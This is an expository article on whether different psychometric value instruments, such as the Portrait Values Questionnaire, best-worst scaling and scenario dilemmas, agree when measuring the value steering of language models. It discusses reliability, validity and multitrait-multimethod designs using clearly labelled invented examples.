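# Do different value instruments agree on whether a language model was steered?

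## What would it mean for several instruments to agree that a model was steered?

Value steering means changing the outputs of a language model (a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word) so that they express a chosen value or ideology more strongly. To find out whether the steering worked, researchers give the model an instrument, which is a fixed procedure that turns answers into scores for named values or political positions. Psychologists built several of these for people. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), respondents rate how similar they are to briefly described people. In the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), they rate how important named values are as guiding principles in their lives. In best-worst scaling, they pick the most and least important items from each of several small sets. Scenario measures infer values from choices, ratings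 or free text about concrete situations. No published study appears to have given all four kinds to one steered model, so the evidence on whether they agree has to come from partial comparisons.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts to steer a model toward benevolence. One of them consists of little more than a statement that the model values benevolence and a definition of the word. Suppose a model given this prompt fills in the PVQ and gives the highest rating to a portrait of someone who looks after the people close to them. It then gets a dilemma from the same study. Emily leads a software team that is near a deadline, and Jake, who is on the team, has fallen behind because of trouble at home. The model has to say whether Emily should ask him to work extra hours.

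The questionnaire and the dilemma agree if the model used to back the deadline and now backs Jake. They disagree if it says it is very much like kind people but still recommends the overtime. Such a disagreement would not be very surprising, since *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, lists several studies in which a model's forced-choice and free-form answers pointed to different values.

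### The circle of values

Most of this research takes its list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz (2022) describes values as desirable goals that hold across situations and that each person orders by importance. His theory has ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, placing values close together if a single act can serve both and across from each other if they conflict. Defying authority, for example, serves self-direction and stimulation, which are neighbours, but conflicts with conformity, which lies across the circle from them.

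Four of the ten values come up most often when the target is benevolence. Benevolence and universalism are next to each other in the part of the circle Schwartz calls self-transcendence, concern for the interests of others. Power and achievement are opposite them in self-enhancement, the pursuit of one's own success and dominance. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) later divided the same circle into nineteen narrower values, splitting some of the four into more parts than others.

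| Value | Goal | In the nineteen-value version |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one often deals with | Splits into caring and dependability |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature | Splits into concern, nature and tolerance |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Splits into dominance and resources; public image becomes a separate value, face |
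| Achievement | Success by social standards | Stays whole, but covers only success as others judge it |

The circle predicts how steering a model toward one value should affect the others. A model pushed toward benevolence should probably move somewhat toward universalism too, and it should move away from power and achievement. These predictions are loose. Schwartz and colleagues compare the circle to the continuum of colours, where the borders between neighbours are partly a matter of convention. They warn that distances around the circle may be unequal, so the value directly opposite another may not be the one it conflicts with most. Neighbouring values can also switch places, as benevolence and universalism did in about half of the PVQ samples they examined.

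### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering vectors

Prompting adds an instruction to the model's input and leaves the model itself unchanged. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) added the words "Answer as a person that is" to the questionnaire's instructions, followed by a phrase for one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". To avoid repeating the questionnaire's items in the prompt, they took the phrases from a best-worst scale and scored the answers with the PVQ. This precaution is sensible, but different wording only partly removes the overlap, because a prompt that names benevolence nearly determines the answer to an item about caring for others. It is harder to tell which value a dilemma tests, at least when the dilemma doesn't name the value. Han and colleagues instructed the model that generated their dilemmas to leave the name out.

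In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a fairly small set of examples, or on people's judgements of its replies. This changes the numerical parameters that produce its text, so the effect persists without any instruction in the prompt. Ye and colleagues describe several versions: training on dialogues annotated for a trait, attaching small trainable modules for particular traits, and "value injection", which fine-tunes a model to simulate the opinions of people with given values. The choice of training examples can favour one instrument over another. For example, training on short self-descriptions is very similar to training on a questionnaire, and its effect may not carry over to advice about Jake's overtime.

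A steering vector acts on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. Han and colleagues start from 26,334 real user queries that bear on Schwartz's values. They generate replies and have a second model sort them into those that express the target value and those that do not. Then they average the activations within each group, at a given layer of the network, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the vector v. While the steered model writes, they add it to the activation h at every position in the text:

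h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the steering strength. They build two vectors for each value, an "intrinsic" one from replies to the bare queries and a "prompted" one from replies written under a value prompt. Raising α raised PVQ scores but lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so they chose the highest strength that lowered MMLU by less than five points, which was 4 for the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. However, they picked the layer by its PVQ scores, which favors that questionnaire and makes a gain on the dilemmas more independent evidence.

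### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently an instrument returns the same score when nothing has changed. Psychologists who test people can assume fairly stable traits and attribute much of the inconsistency to the test. Ye and colleagues point out that language models are unstable respondents, so the inconsistency can also come from the model. They report that models often show high internal consistency on closed-choice personality tests, with values above 0.8 on Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of how closely a test's items correlate. Yet the same models change their answers when the wording of the questions or the order of the options changes.

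Measurement error is a bigger problem in steering studies than in ordinary testing. A shift is the steered model's score minus the same model's unsteered score, so it includes the error in both. If the two errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of s, the error in the shift has a standard deviation of √2 × s, or about 1.4s. An instrument that is precise enough to describe a model can therefore be too noisy to detect a modest change in it.

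A consistent instrument can still measure the wrong thing. Validity is the degree to which an instrument measures what it is supposed to measure, and two forms matter most for comparing instruments. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced the terms for both and proposed examining them in a single table of correlations. Convergent validity is the degree to which different instruments for the same value agree. If the PVQ and the dilemmas both show more benevolence after steering, that is evidence of convergent validity. Discriminant validity is the degree to which scores for different values stay distinct where they should in theory. Benevolence and universalism are neighbours on the circle, so some joint movement is compatible with discriminant validity, but a joint rise in benevolence and power would be harder to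 reconcile with it.

Steering can also easily raise the benevolence score by accident. Ye and colleagues cite findings that some models tend to give high or low ratings whatever the item, and that models often agree with both a statement and its reverse. If steering strengthened a tendency to give high ratings, the scores for all values would rise, and a researcher who looked only at benevolence would report a success. Rozen and colleagues follow the recommended practice of subtracting the average rating across all items from each value's score. This cancels a uniform rise, but not one that favours socially approved answers.

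### Three kinds of agreement

Two instruments can agree about a steered model in three senses, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for proof of another.

Agreement on ranking means that both instruments put a single model's values in the same order, say benevolence first and power last. This can easily occur without steering. Rozen and colleagues note that people in most societies rank care for those close to them high and dominance low, so agreement may show only that the model's ranking resembles the usual human pattern.

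Two instruments agree on the shift when both register a change in the same direction and, on some common scale, of similar size. They can disagree on the shift even when their rankings match perfectly. For example, steering might raise a model's PVQ score for benevolence by half a point and leave its scenario choices unchanged. If benevolence already ranked first on both instruments, it stays first, and the rankings agree before and after. Instruments can also agree on the shift but disagree on the rankings. Benevolence might gain equally on both instruments but remain first on the PVQ and third in the scenarios, behind achievement and security.

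Two instruments agree on the order of methods when they rank several ways of steering the same way. Han and colleagues report a case where two formats of the English PVQ both showed a gain but ranked the methods differently. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another open model, at strength 4. On the fixed six-point scale, the intrinsic vector raised scores by an average of 1.54 points and the prompted vector by 1.02. With free-text answers, which another model scored from 0 to 10, the prompted vector had the larger gain, 0.88 points against 0.63. At strength 2, the prompted vector came out ahead in both formats. The questions had the same content throughout, so changing the answer format was enough to change the winner at strength 4.

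Two instruments can also rank steering methods in the same order when the shifts they measure differ in direction. Suppose a prompt, a vector and fine-tuning raise a model's questionnaire score by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 points, and change its share of benevolent scenario choices by +5, −2 and −8 percentage points. Both instruments rank the prompt first and fine-tuning last, but they disagree on whether the vector and fine-tuning worked, which raised the questionnaire score but lowered the share of benevolent choices.

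Only agreement on the shift matters for deciding whether a model was steered. Someone choosing between a prompt and a vector also needs agreement on the order of methods. Agreement on ranking helps establish that the instruments measure the same values, but it cannot show that anything shifted.

### How much room was left?

Comparing shifts requires a common footing, and raw scores do not provide one. Consider an invented example. A model's PVQ score for benevolence rises from 5.5 to 5.8 on a scale that ends at 6. Its benevolent choices in a set of scenarios rise from 40% to 70%. The questionnaire shift covers 6% of the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top, and the scenario shift covers 30%, which looks like a fivefold disagreement. But the questionnaire had only 0.5 points left to gain. Dividing each shift by the room above the starting score gives:

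- PVQ: (5.8 − 5.5) / (6 − 5.5) = 60%
- Scenarios: (70 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 50%

On this footing the two instruments nearly agree, and the questionnaire shows slightly the larger effect.

This problem arises in practice for benevolence, because many models score high on it before anyone steers them. Han and colleagues correlated the unsteered PVQ scores with the size of the shift and found r = −0.66 for intrinsic vectors and −0.74 for prompted ones, so higher initial scores tended to go with smaller gains. They take this as confirmation of a ceiling effect, but the inference is less secure than it sounds. The shift is the steered score minus the unsteered score, so the unsteered score is on both sides of the correlation. If steered and unsteered scores were uncorrelated and had equal spread, the expected correlation between the unsteered score and the shift would already be about −0.71.

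Their dilemma about Emily and Jake is more direct evidence. Without steering, the model suggested flexible hours, a lighter workload and, if possible, a later deadline. With the intrinsic benevolence vector, it said outright that Emily should not ask for the extra hours, and it also suggested counselling or time off. A judge has little basis for choosing between these replies. The ceiling is therefore not limited to questionnaires. It is also harder to correct for here, because the judge decides only which reply expresses more benevolence, so there is no starting score to show how much room was left for an increase.

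Even where the division is possible, it can make weak evidence look strong. The 40-item PVQ has only four benevolence items, so an average of 5.5 is two steps short of the maximum, and a rise of 0.3 is roughly one answer moving up by one step. If the invented scenario test had a hundred items, its rise from 40% to 70% would be a net change of thirty choices. The two percentages are close, but rewording one question could erase the PVQ rise.

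## How do the instruments work, and do they agree for people?

The SVS and the PVQ cover the same ten values. *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, by Lee, Soutar and Louviere, describes the usual procedure for the SVS. Respondents rate 57 items, each a word or short phrase with an explanation in brackets, such as "creativity" with "uniqueness, imagination". The scale has nine points, from −1 (opposed to my principles) through 0 (not important), 3 (important) and 6 (very important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Respondents first choose the item most important to them and rate it. Then they choose the item most opposed to their values and rate it −1 or, if they oppose none, choose the least important item and rate it 0 or 1. Finally, they rate the remaining 55.

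Five of the items measure benevolence: helpful, honest, forgiving, loyal and responsible. The benevolence score is the average of their ratings, so someone who rates them 6, 7, 5, 6 and 6 scores 6. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, uses only 46 of the 57 items to score the ten values, because those 46 have nearly the same meaning across countries.

A high score means the respondent says benevolence is an important guiding principle in their life. It doesn't mean benevolence matters more to them than other values, since they can give power a 6 as well. Subtracting each respondent's average rating corrects for a habit of rating every value highly, but Lee and colleagues warn that it can also remove real differences.

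### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

People with little schooling had difficulty with the SVS, and Schwartz designed the PVQ to measure the same values with a more concrete task. Respondents read short portraits of people and answer "How much like you is this person?" on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" (1) to "very much like me" (6). The portraits describe what someone wants without naming the value behind it.

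The 21-item version, the PVQ-21, has two benevolence portraits. One begins "It's very important to him to help the people around him." The other describes a man who is loyal to his friends and wants to devote himself to those close to him. The benevolence score is the average of the two answers, and a high score means respondents see themselves as similar to the people described. Researchers must infer respondents' own values from that similarity.

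Schwartz had respondents compare the portrait with themselves, rather than themselves with the portrait, to keep their attention on the few things the portrait mentions. If they started from themselves, they might think of many traits the portrait leaves out and overlook a similarity in values.

Schwartz and his colleagues wrote the portraits in three ways. They built some from the definitions of the values, using terms that do not appear in the SVS. They paraphrased SVS items for others, and for the rest they made abstract SVS items more concrete. "Pleasure", for example, became a portrait of someone who finds it important to do things that give him pleasure. The PVQ and the SVS therefore share some content as well as their theory, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between instruments developed separately.

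The versions of the PVQ differ mostly in how many portraits they have for each value. The PVQ-21, which Schwartz proposed for the European Social Survey, has two for every value except universalism, which has three. The PVQ-40 has between three and six, according to the scoring key in Carepatron's *Portrait Values Questionnaire*, a copy of the form for practitioners. The revised version, or PVQ-RR, has 57 short statements for the nineteen narrower values, or three per value. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (2018) gives "It is important to her to care for nature" as an example. The PVQ-RR has no single benevolence score among the nineteen, because it measures caring and dependability separately.

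Changing one answer by one step moves the benevolence score by 0.25 points on the PVQ-40, which has four benevolence items, and by 0.5 points on the PVQ-21, which has two. It moves the caring score on the PVQ-RR by 0.33 points. A reported half-point gain in benevolence on the PVQ-21 could therefore come from one answer changing by one step.

Short versions also have trouble separating neighbouring values. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz, in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values*, describe early tests of the European Social Survey version that pointed to low discriminant validity for the ten values. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reviews several PVQ-21 studies that could identify only seven values and had to merge some neighbouring pairs. The longer PVQ-RR has a better record. In *Measuring the refined theory of individual values*,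 which covers 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups and two more in most of them. This is a reason to prefer the PVQ-RR in a study of steering toward benevolence if the study needs to keep universalism distinct.

### Best-worst scaling

For their best-worst task, Lee and colleagues combined three SVS items into one entry for each of the ten values. The entry for benevolence is "Helpful, honest, forgiving". In one of their sample sets, it appears with entries for achievement, universalism, tradition and security. If a respondent marks universalism as most important and achievement as least important, benevolence is left unmarked and its score does not change.

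Each respondent worked through eleven such sets. In one version of the design each value appeared six times and met every other value three times, and in a complementary version each value appeared five times. This balance matters because a value that appeared mostly beside unpopular ones would win more often. The score for a value is

score = (times chosen as most important − times chosen as least important) / times shown

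If a respondent sees benevolence six times and picks it as most important three times and least important once, its score is (3 − 1)/6, or about 0.33. Soutar (2021) explains that a score of 1 means the respondent always chose the value as most important, and −1 means they always chose it as least important. A score of 0 can mean either that they never chose it or that they chose it equally often as most and least important.

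An invented example shows what happens when one value becomes more important. Four values are arranged in four sets of three, so each appears three times. Before steering, the model ranks universalism first, then benevolence, achievement and power. After steering, it ranks benevolence first and universalism second.

| Set | Most and least important before | Most and least important after |
|---|---|---|
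| Benevolence, universalism, power | Universalism, power | Benevolence, power |
| Benevolence, universalism, achievement | Universalism, achievement | Benevolence, achievement |
| Benevolence, power, achievement | Benevolence, power | Benevolence, power |
| Universalism, power, achievement | Universalism, power | Universalism, power |

Before steering, the scores are 1 for universalism, 1/3 for benevolence, −1/3 for achievement and −1 for power. After steering, benevolence scores 1 and universalism 1/3, while the other two are unchanged. The scores add up to zero both times.

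They have to, whatever the model chooses. Every set produces one "most important" and one "least important". With K sets there are K choices of each kind, and if every value appears n times, the sum of all scores is

(K − K) / n = 0

A rise in benevolence must therefore lower at least one other value. The ten averages that Lee and colleagues report for their Australian respondents, including 0.40 for benevolence and −0.55 for power, also add up to zero apart from rounding (the total is −0.01).

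Psychologists call such scores ipsative, and the built-in trade-off also affects the correlations between values. In the example, the score for universalism fell, although universalism is next to benevolence on Schwartz's circle and should, if anything, rise with it. The scores for the opposing values, power and achievement, did not change because they were already at the bottom. On the PVQ, the same model could have rated both benevolence and universalism higher. The two instruments would then disagree about universalism even if both had worked as intended. A fall in one best-worst score is therefore poor evidence that the steering weakened that value in any absolute sense.

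The method's advantage is that respondents can't call every value important. It is also quicker, since questionnaires with the SVS took an average of 12 minutes longer than otherwise identical ones with the best-worst task. *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach* (Lee, Sneddon and colleagues, 2019) presents a later version that covers the nineteen narrower values and adds one for animal welfare.

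### Scenario measures

Schwartz objects to measuring values through concrete situations because the answers also depend on circumstances. He discusses a short survey in which people choose between national goals. When researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of people they classified as materialist changed substantially. In most of the samples Schwartz compared, people who valued self-direction and universalism tended to endorse another of the survey's goals, giving people more say in government decisions. In Israel, the people who most valued conformity, security and tradition endorsed it most strongly, possibly because conservative groups opposed the policies of the government at the time.

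The same objection applies to the dilemma about Jake's overtime. A model's recommendation that Jake work the extra hours may reflect little concern for him, or concern for the colleagues who would otherwise have to do his share. Schwartz concludes that inferring values from specific opinions requires a large number of questions from many areas of life.

Giving questionnaires to language models raises an equally serious objection. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) points out that models have probably seen the common questionnaires in their training data and may reproduce familiar answers. It also says it is unclear whether a model's replies to abstract items match what it does in concrete situations. Scenario measures are meant to be closer to ordinary use. Some have the model choose an action, while others have it rate a reply or write one.

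#### Choosing between two actions

The simplest format is a forced choice. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) uses scenarios with two legitimate options and no correct answer. The score is the proportion of scenarios in which the model picks the option the researchers designated in advance. The scenarios measure the dimensions of the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which do not translate into Schwartz's values, but the format works for any pair of competing values. If a model faced 100 dilemmas like Jake's and backed the person in trouble in 70 of them, its benevolence score would be 0.70. The score would mean that the model usually prefers the benevolent action to these particular alternatives. If the alternatives were less attractive, the same model would score higher.

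A forced-choice question measures values only if neither option is plainly wrong. Didenko and colleagues describe MoralChoice, a collection of moral scenarios with 687 cases where human annotators largely agreed on the right action and 680 where they did not. A model that gives the accepted answer in the easy cases may only know what people approve of. The ambiguous cases are more informative about priorities, and a later benchmark took only those from the collection.

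Language models also tend to favour certain answer positions or labels. On a balanced set of 1,000 four-option questions, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. For two-option items, researchers usually correct for this by presenting each item twice, once in each order. A model that always picks the first option then scores 0.5, but so does a model that weights the two values equally. A score near 0.5 therefore needs a separate check of how often the answer changed with the order.

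A forced choice can also make a model appear to have a preference. Didenko and colleagues mention spot checks of another two-option benchmark, CDEval, in which GPT-4 answered freely. Five of its six answers favoured neither side, whereas the two-option format would have forced it to pick one.

#### Rating prepared replies

Value Portrait keeps the rating scale of the PVQ but replaces the portraits with replies to real questions. Han and colleagues collected questions that people had asked chatbots or sent to a Reddit forum and an advice column, and kept 104 after filtering them with a model and by hand. GPT-4o wrote five different replies to each, giving 520 query-response pairs. The researchers had first tried to generate each reply for a particular value, but only 11.25% of those replies matched the intended value.

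They then used people to find out which values the replies reflected. The 681 participants, an average of 46 for each pair, rated how similar a reply was to their own thoughts, on the same six-point scale as the PVQ, and then filled in the PVQ-21. For every reply and value, the researchers correlated the ratings with the participants' PVQ-21 scores. They tagged a reply "benevolence" if its correlation with benevolence was stronger than 0.3 and statistically significant at the 5% level.

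An invented item in this style might pair a letter from Emily about the deadline with a reply that tells her to send Jake home and divide the work among the others. If people with high benevolence scores tend to find the reply similar to their own thoughts, the item becomes a benevolence item. The model rates the item under six versions of the prompt, three of which reverse the order of the answer options. Its benevolence score is its average rating on benevolence items minus its average rating on all items. A high score means that the model rates replies that benevolent people identify with as more like its own thoughts than replies in general.

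This procedure doesn't require anyone to guess which value a text expresses, and such guesses seem unreliable. Han and colleagues took texts from two older datasets with value labels, ValueNet and FULCRA, and had people rate how similar the texts were to their own thoughts. The pattern of correlations matched the original label for only 5% of the ValueNet items and 10% of the FULCRA items.

However, some of the tags are probably accidental. Testing 520 replies against ten values produced 5,200 correlations, of which 549 passed. In a sample of 46 people, a correlation of 0.3 is only just significant at the 5% level, so roughly 220 would have passed by chance even if none of the replies had any real connection to any value. Averaging over many items should reduce the effect of these accidental tags. Value Portrait also depends on the PVQ, because the PVQ-21 supplied the scores behind every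 tag. If a steered model gains on both, the two results are not fully independent confirmations.

#### Scoring free text

A model can also write its own answer, which a second language model can then judge. The judge rates how strongly the answer expresses benevolence, or it compares two answers and picks the more benevolent one, as it did with the replies about Jake. Its score measures how benevolent the text appears, and in ValueNet and FULCRA this kind of perceived value rarely matched people's actual values. A reply can sound warm to a judge even if benevolent people wouldn't identify with it, so a judge and Value Portrait could reasonably disagree about the same reply.

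Generative Psychometrics for Values first uses a language model to break the text into short statements that each express an attitude. Another model, fine-tuned for this purpose, estimates whether each statement is relevant to a value and whether it supports or opposes that value. The method then combines these estimates into a score for each value. A high benevolence score means that the statements relevant to benevolence mostly support it. If an answer contains only one statement relevant to a value, the score for that value depends on that statement alone.

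Free text allows answers that the other formats rule out. For example, the model can advise Emily to ask for a later deadline and avoid choosing between Jake and the project. Free text is closer to how people use language models, but it also lets a steered model change its wording a great deal without changing what it recommends.

### Do the SVS and the PVQ agree about people?

The best evidence on the two questionnaires comes from Schwartz, Melech and colleagues (2001), in *Extending the cross-cultural validity of the theory of basic human values*, who measured the values of 200 Israeli students with both. Schwartz reports the correlations, after controlling for each student's average rating on each instrument:

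| Value | Correlation between SVS and PVQ |
|---|---|
| Stimulation | .70 |
| Security | .67 |
| Self-direction | .63 |
| Power | .60 |
| Benevolence | .55 |
| Universalism | .55 |
| Achievement | .53 |
| Tradition | .50 |
| Hedonism | .50 |
| Conformity | .44 |

The average correlation is .57. Each value correlated more strongly with itself across the two questionnaires than with any other value, which supports the claim that the questionnaires measure the same ten values. Schwartz mentions two replications, one with 321 German students and one with students in eastern Ukraine, that gave virtually the same findings.

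A correlation of .55 for benevolence is substantial, but the two instruments still often rank students differently. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the SVS and the PVQ agree on which student values benevolence more in about 69% of randomly chosen pairs of these students, compared with 50% by chance. The sample is fairly small for this purpose, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about .45 to .64.

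Much of the disagreement is probably measurement error. With only a few items per value, the internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) of the benevolence scores was .61 on the PVQ and .67 on the SVS. A standard correction estimates what the correlation would be if neither score contained random error:

.55 / √(.61 × .67) ≈ .86

By this estimate, the two questionnaires measure nearly the same thing. However, alpha may underestimate the PVQ's reliability, since its items are meant to cover different aspects of a value. When Israeli students took the PVQ twice, two weeks apart, their benevolence scores correlated at .82. Using .82 instead of .61 lowers the corrected correlation to about .74. Both estimates are rough because the correction assumes that the errors on the two instruments are unrelated.

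In a German study, students took the PVQ twice, six weeks apart, and their benevolence scores correlated at .62. That is only slightly higher than the .55 correlation between the two different questionnaires in Israel. In steering studies too, a difference between two instruments means little unless the researchers know how much each instrument's results vary when it is repeated.

The two questionnaires agree much more closely when Schwartz compares average rankings. For each questionnaire, he averaged the importance of each of the ten values across the whole sample, then correlated the two lists. The correlation was .95 for the Israeli students and .99 for a sample of German students. It was .83 in Italy, but there the two questionnaires went to different samples a year apart. Averages agree better than individual scores because random errors cancel out across many people, and because people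 in most countries rank the values in a similar order.

Agreement about individuals is more relevant to steering, because comparing a steered model with its unsteered original is like comparing two respondents to see which scores higher on benevolence. But strong steering may create a much larger difference than the usual one between two students, and two instruments are more likely to agree on a large difference.

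### Does best-worst scaling give the same answer?

Lee and colleagues compared best-worst scaling with the SVS in an online panel in Western Australia. They randomly assigned 202 people to the SVS and 404 to the best-worst task. Benevolence came first with both methods, and stimulation, tradition and power took the last three places in the same order. The rank correlation between the two sets of averages works out at about .96. Four values tied at 4.36 on the SVS but ranged from 0.06 to 0.18 on the best-worst scale. Forcing people to choose apparently revealed small differences in priority that the ratings had missed.

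Nobody in this study took both instruments, so it can't show whether they agree about individuals. However, the researchers did use each set of scores to map how the values relate to each other. The order of the values around the circle correlated with Schwartz's theory at .99 for best-worst scaling and .73 for the SVS. Part of that gap may not be due to the format, because the SVS group was only half as large and the map used uncorrected SVS scores, as Schwartz recommends.

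Lee and colleagues (2019) ran three studies with 784, 439 and 383 people. The third compares the newer best-worst scale with the PVQ-RR and with behaviours that express the values. They report convergent and discriminant validity for all nineteen values, and the best-worst answers were also reliable when people took the test again. This is the most direct human evidence that ratings of portraits and forced choices between values can measure the same thing. It is a harder test than comparing the SVS with the PVQ, because portrait ratings and forced choices have much less in common. Instruments that converge in this sense can still disagree about many individuals, as the Israeli correlations show.

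Older research on ratings and rankings fits this pattern. Lee and colleagues cite many studies in which both formats put values in a similar order on average, and others in which the correlations between values differed between formats. Researchers can therefore probably use either format to find which value comes first, but their choice may affect which other values appear to correlate with benevolence.

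### Do the scores predict what people do?

Questionnaires could agree with each other even if they all measured only lip service. On this concern, Schwartz cites research from Finland and Israel in which the values people reported were unrelated to their tendency to present themselves in a socially approved light. He also reports that PVQ scores correlate with various kinds of behaviour, mostly in the predicted direction, though many of the correlations are small.

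Among 200 Israelis, the importance they gave to power correlated at .42 with problems of autocratic behaviour, such as manipulating and dominating others. This was the strongest link between any value and that behaviour, and it accounts for about 18% of the differences between people. Benevolence correlated at −.18, which accounts for about 3%. In a South African sample of 3,210 people, alcohol use correlated at −.18 with tradition, .12 with hedonism and almost zero with benevolence. Schwartz notes that other factors must matter more for drinking.

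Scoring makes a considerable difference. Lee and colleagues asked their respondents how often they engaged in twenty behaviours, two for each value, and calculated all 200 correlations between values and behaviours. With raw SVS scores, 111 were significant, including 55 between values and behaviours that should have had little to do with each other. Only seven of these unexpected correlations remained after the scores were corrected for each person's average rating, and best-worst scaling produced eight without any correction. In *An Examination of the Relationship between Values and Holiday Benefits across Cultures*, Lee, Soutar and colleagues related values to what people in four countries wanted from a holiday, and found more significant correlations with best-worst scores than with ratings.

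*An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* offers some evidence that choices do not always predict behaviour better than questionnaires. In the study, 271 university students completed the PVQ-RR and several other instruments, including a task in which they repeatedly chose how to divide points between themselves and a stranger. Of the three instruments reliable enough to compare, the PVQ-RR was the strongest predictor of prosocial behaviour, mental health and pro-environmental behaviour. This may be because a questionnaire averages over many situations in a person's life, while a choice task samples only one kind. Language models have no such life to report on, so this advantage may not carry over to them.

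The formats differ most in what they require of the respondent, whether a person or a model:

| Instrument | What the respondent has to do | Can all values score high together? |
|---|---|---|
| SVS | Judge how important a named value is as a guiding principle | Yes, before correction for average ratings |
| PVQ | Judge how similar a described person is to oneself | Yes, before correction for average ratings |
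| Best-worst scaling | Pick one value as most important and one as least important in every set | No, the scores always sum to zero in a balanced design |
| Choice between actions | Back one action and give up the other, even if both seem right | No, if the two actions express competing values |
| Rating of prepared replies | Judge how similar someone else's advice is to one's own thoughts | Yes, before correction for average ratings |
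| Free text | Write an answer, with the option of avoiding the conflict | Yes, if the judge scores each value separately |

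## How does a multitrait-multimethod design test agreement?

Part of every value score comes from the instrument's format, which psychologists call a method effect. For example, a tendency to give high ratings raises all ten PVQ scores. A single correlation can't reveal a method effect, because if PVQ scores for benevolence and universalism rise and fall together, the two values may be related or the rating scale may be affecting both scores. Campbell and Fiske argued that separating these explanations requires at least two traits and two methods in the same study, which is why the design is called multitrait-multimethod (MTMM).

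### A small matrix

Suppose researchers steer one model in 30 ways: toward five target values, at three strengths, with two wordings of the prompt. Each combination is a configuration. In every configuration the model fills in the PVQ and answers a set of scenarios, which has separate dilemmas for benevolence and for power. That gives four scores per configuration, and the researchers correlate each pair of scores across the 30 configurations. With invented numbers, the result might be:

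| | PVQ benevolence | PVQ power | Scenario benevolence | Scenario power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ benevolence | (0.92) | | | |
| PVQ power | 0.80 | (0.90) | | |
| Scenario benevolence | 0.72 | 0.45 | (0.85) | |
| Scenario power | 0.35 | 0.55 | −0.10 | (0.80) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations the researchers would expect if they gave the same instrument to the same configurations twice. Campbell and Fiske apply four criteria to the rest:

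1. Scores for the same value on different instruments should correlate clearly above zero. Here they correlate at 0.72 for benevolence and 0.55 for power, which is evidence of convergent validity.
2. Each of these correlations should be higher than those between different values on different instruments. Both pass, since the highest of the latter is 0.45.
3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different values on the same instrument. Benevolence fails, because PVQ benevolence correlates at 0.72 with scenario benevolence but at 0.80 with PVQ power. Power fails by more.
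4. The pattern of correlations among the values should be the same on every instrument. Benevolence and power rise together on the PVQ but hardly move together in the scenarios, so this looks doubtful too.

The full matrix shows that the PVQ's format affects its scores more than the value being measured does. A configuration's PVQ score for power predicts its PVQ score for benevolence better than its benevolence score in the scenarios does. Reporting only the 0.72 would hide this and make the results look encouraging.

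The matrix also gives a rough idea of how large the method effect is. Campbell and Fiske compare the correlation between two traits on one instrument with the correlation between the same traits across instruments. Benevolence and power correlate at 0.80 on the PVQ but average 0.40 across the two instruments, which suggests that the questionnaire itself raises the correlation. On the scenarios, the correlation is −0.10, below the cross-instrument average, perhaps because some of the dilemmas set benevolence against power.

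Even the average of 0.40 is suspiciously high, since the two values are opposed on Schwartz's circle. The two instruments may share a method effect, such as a preference for emphatic answers, which would raise all the correlations between the instruments, including the 0.72. Campbell and Fiske therefore give more weight to how far the same-value correlations exceed the others than to their absolute size.

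The fourth criterion needs a third value, because two values have only one correlation per instrument and therefore no pattern. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an index for this criterion, which is the correlation between one instrument's list of correlations and the other's. Suppose universalism joins the matrix, and the correlations for benevolence–universalism, benevolence–power and universalism–power are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.78 on the PVQ and 0.50, −0.10 and −0.15 in the scenarios. The index is 0.98, nearly perfect, even though all three values rise together only on the PVQ. Marsh and colleagues therefore also compare the average correlation on each instrument, which here is 0.81 on the PVQ and 0.08 in the scenarios.

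Few of the human studies that Campbell and Fiske reviewed met all these conditions. In one from 1934, students' ratings of their peers' courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The method usually affected scores more than the trait did. A steering study that fails the third criterion would therefore share a problem with many human studies, and the failure would not prove that the steering did nothing.

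When two instruments do not converge at all, Campbell and Fiske consider three explanations. Both instruments may be poor, one of them may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. The third could apply to steering if a prompt changed how a model describes itself without changing what it advises Emily to do about Jake's overtime. Both instruments would then be working, and their low correlation would show that the steering affected the model's self-description but not its advice.

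### Configurations in place of people

In psychology, each row of the data behind the matrix is a person, and people's values vary naturally. In a steering study, the researchers create the variation, so their choices affect every correlation.

The 30 configurations need several target values, so that benevolence and power can vary separately. If all of them steered toward benevolence at different strengths, benevolence scores would go up as power scores went down, and every score would correlate strongly with every other, positively or negatively. Such data could show convergence but could hardly show that the instruments distinguish one value from another.

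The range of strengths matters just as much. Suppose each extra unit of strength raises the score on both instruments by half the standard deviation of their random noise, and that the noise on one is unrelated to the noise on the other. If V is the variance of the strengths, the correlation between the two scores is

r = V / (V + 4)

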